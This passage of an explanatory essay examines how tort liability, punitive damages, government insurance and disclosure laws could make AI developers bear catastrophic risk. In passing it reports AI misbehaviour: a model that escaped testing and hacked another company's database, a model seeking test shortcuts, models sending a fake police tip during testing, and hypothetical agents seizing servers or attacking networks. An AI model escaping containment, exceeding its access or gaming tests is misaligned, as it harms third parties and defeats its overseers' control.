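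The Supreme Court also limits punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a loss of $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a punitive award of 145 times the compensation and warned that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Punitive damages of nine times their compensation would give the trial participants $90 million, less than a twentieth of what Weil's scheme requires.

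Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that potential harm in such cases meant harm to the plaintiff, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside the case, which may be a greater obstacle to Weil's scheme than the ratio of punitive damages to actual loss.

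Weil does not expect courts to adopt his proposal on their own. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for an injurer's chance of escaping liability, whether or not the injurer acted with malice, and courts did not follow them. A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a statute would give developers the fair warning that due process requires. But the legislature could not overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. Weil also concedes that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, though he thinks they might if the alternative were a ban on advanced models.

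Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead impose extra damages when a developer wrongfully injures someone without having hired independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. A court could apply this rule without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But he doubts that any such change to liability would be enough.

### Can a jury estimate a tiny probability?

Weil would have expert witnesses use tests of the model to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model could take it and the chance that it would if it could. If those figures were 5 per cent and 4 per cent, the risk from that route would be 0.2 per cent, as in the clinical-trial example. Adding up the expected harm from each route would give a minimum for N, since the experts might have missed other routes.

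Small disagreements about the risk can have large effects on the award. If one expert estimated the risk at 0.02 per cent and another at 2 per cent, the punitive damages would be $200 million under the first estimate and $20 billion under the second. Weil replies that juries need not be precise, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. This holds only if the developer can pay every award. If one jury in five awarded $10 billion and the rest awarded nothing, the average award would be the correct $2 billion, but a developer with $5 billion would pay an average of only $1 billion.

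In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four objections to Weil's scheme. It would require a major change in the law of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without using all the available information. Finally, developers would learn little from the awards about which dangers to reduce, so they might consider lawyers a less risky investment than safety.

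Weil again argues that regulators need the same estimates earlier and with less information, and adds that they must also know which precautions work. But his own rules weaken the point about timing. He wants the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at deployment, without raising the estimate because an accident later happened. The accident can suggest which routes to investigate and reveal what the company should have known. Apart from that, the jury has to estimate the same number a regulator would have needed before deployment.

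### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's proposed government insurance would make developers pay for the risk in advance. Anyone using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each in a regular survey. For the system in Weil's example, the fee would be $2 billion, whether or not a near miss ever happened. A developer that halved the risk before paying would save $1 billion, if the surveyed experts recognised the improvement.

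Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents and could leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee. He would also use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays respondents for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If experts predict that 10 per cent of their colleagues will call a disaster likely, and 30 per cent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, each respondent then does best by answering honestly, as long as enough others do too. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

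He would spend part of the revenue on safety research chosen by the developers, with a larger public subsidy for projects that attract many contributors. Under the usual formula for such schemes, a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no subsidy, while one that received $1 million from each of four developers would get a $12 million subsidy.

The fee solves the timing problem, but it may not reward developers for taking precautions. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. The old nuclear fees he criticises were similarly based on a plant's power output. Unless the survey also compared developers' precautions, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models of the same size.

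*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a structure closer to the one for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million of damage, the industry's shared fund covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The government could offer AI developers similar support and, in return, require them to improve their security, disclose more and contribute to the cost. But if the coverage limits were the same, the private sector would pay for less than 1.4 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster. Developers would have little financial reason to prevent the remaining damage unless the government charged them for covering it or imposed safety rules.

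A government could not compensate anyone after extinction either, and Trout notes that it too is judgment-proof against such a risk. His fee could still deter, because the developer would pay it before any catastrophe. Weil doubts that a regulator could set the right fee, and told AXRP that one able to do so could instead decide whether to allow the release. But for a catastrophe with no near misses, the only options are a fee based on an uncertain advance estimate or no fee.

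### Were the 2026 agent incidents near misses?

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest how Weil's scheme might work in practice. An OpenAI model escaped from testing and hacked another company's database, which resembles one of Weil's hypothetical near misses, in which a system takes over the server it runs on before its developers shut it down. Better containment might have prevented the break-in and also made it harder for a more dangerous model to escape, so the incident could meet his condition about precautions.

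To win punitive damages, the hacked company would first have to show a loss that tort law recognises. Ramakrishnan points out that a model could repeatedly enter a company's database without damaging it or causing any data loss. The company might spend heavily on investigating and protecting itself, but it would have no claim under existing tort law. He proposes that courts create a new duty to cover such cases. If the intrusion did cause recoverable damage, the company could sue for negligence. Product liability law would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing.

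The company suing the developer would have to show how much worse the incident could have been. If the model was only looking for a shortcut in a test, the developer could argue that the model would never have attempted anything more ambitious. Weil would accept that defence only if the developer had good reason to be confident of this before the incident. Under existing law, the company would also have to prove that the developer acted with malice or recklessness.

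Suppose the break-in caused $5 million of recoverable damage. If the jury found a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the punitive damages would be $10 million, or twice the compensation. If it found a 0.2 per cent chance, they would be $2 billion, or 400 times the compensation. The limit on multiples would allow the full punitive damages for the very small risk but not for the larger one, which is the reverse of what deterrence requires.

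The incidents are evidence against the view that AI systems will never give a warning before a catastrophe, but they do not show that a more capable system, better at avoiding detection, would give one.

### Defendants beyond a court's reach

A developer may also escape payment because its money is in another country. Weil (2024) warns in *The limits of liability* that strict liability rules could drive AI development abroad, and that victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with few assets where the harm occurred. If a developer worth $10 billion keeps only $50 million in the United States, and no foreign court will enforce an American judgment, plaintiffs could collect only $50 million, so a $2 billion award for a near miss would have little more effect than a $50 million one.

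Weil proposes treaties under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce one another's judgments, but he admits that they may not be feasible. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) finds that the law on compensation for cross-border AI harms is poorly developed. Compulsory insurance could help with foreign companies that want to sell in the United States, because the insurer could hold money there. It could not reach a developer that stayed out of the American market but whose model caused harm from abroad.

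Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, people can sue a government only where it has agreed to let them, and Weil doubts that a government would expose itself to large punitive awards after nationalising its AI companies. Even if it did, taxpayers would pay the awards, and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

Filan tested the idea with a hypothetical nuclear accident. The air force drops a bomb on a farmer's field, and five of its six safeguards fail. The bomb does not explode, but it damages the crops. The farmer sues for the crops and for the explosion that nearly happened. Weil was not convinced that damages would make the military more careful, even after such a clear near miss.

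Foreign governments can steal a private developer's models. Making the developer liable for the resulting harm gives it a reason to improve security, but it may still be unable to stop a determined state. Weil therefore accepts that some security rules and direct government help may be necessary. For governments' own use of AI, he considers proposals other than damages, such as "law-following AI", which means AI agents designed to obey the law even when officials instruct them to break it.

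## Can victims prove causation, and will the evidence exist?

A developer that can afford to pay and is within a court's reach still pays nothing if its victims cannot prove that it caused their harm. Tort law normally requires but-for causation: the plaintiff must show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. When the harm involves AI, that can mean proving three separate things.

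Suppose a hacker shuts down an electricity network and causes $1 billion of damage. The network's owner first has to discover that an AI system was involved. Malicious code does not show who or what wrote it, and the police may never catch the hacker. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, so they would have no reason to sue a developer.

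The owner then has to show that the attack would not have succeeded without a particular developer's model. A skilled hacker might have managed it without that model, or with a rival's. A rival's model becomes a more plausible substitute as dangerous capabilities spread. According to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model, and that open models from China would do so within a year and a half.

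In a negligence case, the owner also has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, the owner must show that the test would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have withheld the model or added a safeguard that would have stopped this hacker. Weil argues that this will be difficult because nobody can trace the cause through the inner workings of a model.

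Even then, a court may decide that the hacker's crime breaks the chain of causation, especially if the developer could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts will let such cases proceed, since AI companies themselves have warned of misuse. But they expect states to differ, as they do over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

### What weak proof does to deterrence

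Each gap in the evidence lowers q, the chance that a court holds the developer liable once harm has happened. Suppose the network's owner has a 60 per cent chance of discovering that AI was involved and, if so, an even chance of proving that one developer's model made the difference. Under strict liability, q is then 0.3. A $20 million safeguard that cut the chance of the attack from 5 per cent to 2 per cent would reduce expected harm to society by $30 million, but the developer's expected damages by only $9 million. The developer would not pay for it unless q were above two-thirds.

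Suppose that under negligence the owner also has an even chance of proving that the missing safeguard caused the attack, so q falls to 0.15. A developer without the safeguard would expect to pay $7.5 million, and a developer with it would expect to pay nothing. The developer still does better without the safeguard.

Having to prove that carelessness caused the harm can also undermine the advantage that negligence can have when a developer cannot pay in full. In Ramakrishnan's example, negligence led a developer with $5 billion to choose the advanced safety regime over the basic one, but only assuming that a careless developer always pays after a catastrophe. The advanced regime halves the risk, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. So if a catastrophe happens under the basic regime, the chance that the advanced one would have prevented it is exactly 50 per cent, which does not meet the ordinary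 standard of "more likely than not". A court that applied this standard strictly would reject every claim, and the developer would save $40 million by staying with the basic regime.

### Would strict liability solve the problem?

Weil would remove the need to prove fault by making developers strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for laws against catastrophic AI risk, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design, training and safety decisions is held inside a few laboratories. It has drafted a model state bill under which victims of catastrophic harm would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute also objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

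Under strict liability, the network's owner would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the carelessness caused the attack. The owner would still have to discover that AI was involved and identify the model. In the example, q would rise from 0.15 to 0.3, which is still too low to make the developer buy the safeguard.

Ramakrishnan doubts that judges would stop thinking about fault. Where the evidence of causation is unclear, he expects judges to be more lenient towards plaintiffs whose injurers were plainly careless, whether or not carelessness is officially part of the legal test. More speculatively, he suggests that judges under strict liability might dismiss more cases for lack of causation, including some against developers that were at fault.

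### How courts relax the proof of causation

Ramakrishnan's main reply to Weil is that courts already relax rules that would otherwise defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, an injured customer can rarely prove that they would have obeyed a warning. Under the "heeding presumption", courts let such a case go to the jury on fairly weak evidence. A court could likewise presume that a developer who skipped a safety test would have acted on the result.

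In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to show that the excess, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that a missing safeguard against hacking caused an attack carried out with the model. This would restore the threat of full liability for the developer with $5 billion and make the advanced regime its cheaper choice again.

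Courts have gone further when the fault was clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crew member was noticed missing more than five hours after he was last seen, and the ship's captain did not try to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court made the shipping company pay full damages.

These cases are most useful for linking carelessness to harm. The court in *Zuchowicz* knew which drug the patient had taken and who had prescribed it, but the network's owner may not know which model the hacker used, if any. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is closer to that problem, because the plaintiff could not identify the company that had made the DES, a synthetic hormone, her mother took during pregnancy. California's supreme court allowed her to sue several manufacturers and recover from each according to its share of the market.

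Market share is a worse guide to responsibility for AI harms than for harms from the drug DES, because DES was much the same whoever made it, while AI models differ in what they can do and how easily people can misuse them. Suppose a developer with weak safeguards has 20 per cent of the market, but its model is used to cause 80 per cent of the harm from AI-assisted hacking. Under market-share liability, it would pay for only a quarter of the harm it caused, and its more careful rivals would pay for the rest.

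Asbestos is one of Shavell's examples of a harm that lawsuits handle badly, and Ramakrishnan considers the litigation over it the most important precedent in practice. Courts in those cases radically changed what victims had to prove, though sometimes without saying so clearly. This shows that judges can adapt, but a developer choosing its precautions now cannot know how much they will change the requirements for AI harms.

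### Damages in proportion to the probability

Another approach is to make the developer pay a share of the damage equal to the probability that it was responsible. Under the ordinary rule, if there is a 30 per cent chance that its model made the $1 billion attack possible, it pays nothing, and if the chance is 60 per cent, it pays everything. Under proportional liability, it would pay $300 million in the first case and $600 million in the second. If its model is responsible for 30 per cent of such attacks, proportional liability makes it pay, on average, for the harm it causes, whereas under the ordinary rule it would never pay.

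Proportional liability has a different effect when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. In the $200 billion example, a 50 per cent share would be $100 billion, so the developer with $5 billion would lose everything, as it would under full liability. That would again make the advanced regime its cheapest choice. Ramakrishnan cites a 2009 paper in which Alexander Stremitzer and Avraham Tabbach argue for proportional liability where injurers may be insolvent.

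But even a 3 per cent share of the catastrophe would be $6 billion, enough to ruin a developer that almost certainly had nothing to do with it. Proportional liability also needs a credible estimate of the probability that the developer caused the harm, and it does not help victims who never suspect that AI was involved.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would also make it easier to prove that the developer was careless. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or tort if a human did it, or violated a clear expectation of safety, the case could go to the jury without further evidence about the developer's conduct. He bases this on an existing rule that lets juries infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken reasonable care.

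The rule would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert willing to testify against the industry, since outside testers need developers' cooperation to access models.

The malfunction rule addresses carelessness, not causation. It best fits cases where an AI agent breaks into a network on its own initiative and the victim can trace the attack to that agent. If a hacker hides the purpose of a request and a model helps, the model might not have malfunctioned in any obvious way.

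### Can the release itself be careless?

Weil's *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026) argues that negligence law cannot address some dangers. According to a passage Ramakrishnan quotes from the article, some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court cannot name any reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. On this view, courts applying negligence law judge how carefully a company carried out an activity, not whether it should have done so at all.

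Ramakrishnan thinks a court can treat the release itself as the careless act, but he accepts that some decisions escape review. A truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that negligent. He attributes this to a social norm of accepting the ordinary risks of driving, and sees no similar norm for releasing a model that might behave dangerously. Juries are also unlikely to draw Weil's distinction, since under California's standard instructions they simply consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

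If the plaintiff argues that releasing the model was itself careless, causation is easier to prove, because the hacker could not have used an unreleased model. But the plaintiff would then have to persuade the court that the risks of the whole release outweighed its benefits, which may be harder than pointing to a missing safeguard.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that judges may need to dismiss many negligence claims early to protect model releases that benefit many people. A cautious judge could use the same power to dismiss a claim that a developer should never have released its model.

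He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer claimed instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. This is only weak evidence against Weil, because the leading cases concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, and developers already have safeguards against those harms, such as monitoring users for signs of distress.

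### Does liability discourage developers from looking for danger?

All these rules depend on someone having collected the evidence. According to Ramakrishnan, liability gives developers a reason not to collect it. A test can help a plaintiff prove what the model can do, and it can show that the developer knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can make them test their products. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to test.

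Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw that will cause $200 million of expected harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. Without the test, victims have a 10 per cent chance of proving their case, so the developer expects to pay $20 million if the flaw exists and $2 million on average. If the developer tested and found the flaw, it would fix it, because the test record might otherwise raise the victims' chance of success to 50 per cent and its expected payment to $100 million. Testing would therefore cost the developer $4 million on average, made up of $1 million for the test and $3 million for repairs. It saves an average of $2 million by not testing, although testing and fixing the flaw would prevent an average of $20 million of harm.

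How a developer releases a model also affects what evidence exists. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works), anyone can download them and run the model without leaving the developer such a log.

Suppose a hosted model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling a $1 billion attack, and its logs give victims a 50 per cent chance of proving it. Publishing the weights would double the risk to 4 per cent but cut the victims' chance of success to 10 per cent. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $10 million for the hosted model and only $4 million for the open one, so it would have a reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, the developer would expect to pay nothing for the hosted model and $4 million for the open one if courts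 regarded only the open release as careless.

Open weights can also have benefits, such as allowing independent safety research, and a court applying negligence could take them into account.

Strict liability therefore removes only part of the incentive to avoid evidence. A developer would no longer need to fear that a test would prove it careless, but evidence of causation would become more damaging because the plaintiff would have little else to prove. Proof that the developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but that would rule out Weil's punitive damages for near misses, which already depend on someone discovering the near miss.

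Lawsuits can also uncover evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, accuses OpenAI of compressing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to keep looking for such evidence because juries tend to award more when a company has behaved badly.

Developers do sometimes disclose their failures. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. But disclosing a small incident harms a developer less than publishing evidence that its model could help cause a catastrophe.

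### Extra damages and disclosure laws

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to hire independent experts, and also for those that fail to discover or disclose the harm they cause. In the testing example, tripling the damages for a developer that had not looked for the flaw would raise its expected payment from $2 million to $6 million, more than the $4 million cost of testing and repairs. But this works only if victims win often enough. If their chance of success were 1 per cent, even triple damages would cost the developer only $600,000 on average.

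Extra damages also have little effect on a company that already stands to lose everything. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan therefore considers making officers and directors personally liable if the company did not employ independent investigators. He would also consider penalizing a developer for lacking a precaution that a comparable company used. The omission would only have to be "plausibly" a but-for cause of the catastrophe, which is easier to prove than "more likely than not".

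Disclosure laws apply whether or not a victim wins a lawsuit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to adopt and disclose safety protocols. The catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. These duties could also help plaintiffs, since van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

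A developer that must publish its safety protocols may still not test for every serious danger. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from June 2026, would also require independent audits. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to regulators, and would face civil penalties if they did not comply. Auditors could question a shallow testing programme before anyone was hurt, which addresses the incentive to remain ignorant more directly than any change in damages.

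### What the CLAIM Act would change

On 7 October 2026, Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

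The draft addresses a gap in existing law. The main American statute against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent is to blame. Weil told Bloomberg that existing law might leave nobody liable if an agent did something that would be criminal for a person.

A plaintiff under the CLAIM Act would not have to show that the developer was careless, or that carelessness caused the harm. But if an AI agent attacked a company's network, the company would presumably still have to trace the attack to that agent. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would be closer to a negligence rule. It would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so plaintiffs would still have to argue about what limits were reasonable.

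### Harms that no lawsuit can reach

Some harms would escape liability even with perfect evidence. If a developer's model floods an election campaign with false stories, voters may choose a different government, but no individual voter has suffered an injury or property loss for which tort law awards damages. Weil accepts that liability is unlikely to reach election interference or the spread of misinformation.

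Harm can also be spread so thinly that no victim has enough at stake to sue alone. For example, AI-assisted fraud could cost ten million people $20 each, or $200 million in total. A joint lawsuit could help if the same evidence would prove every claim, but victims in different countries, or of different frauds, would struggle to bring one.

Developers can also endanger the public by changing how their competitors behave. In Weil's example, a leading developer publishes details of how it trained its model. Slower companies use the information to catch up, and other leading developers respond by moving faster and taking less care. If one of those developers then causes a disaster, the victims might be able to sue that developer, but Weil thinks holding the first one liable would be neither feasible nor appropriate. A safety rule that applied to every developer could at least limit how much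 testing they skipped to keep up.
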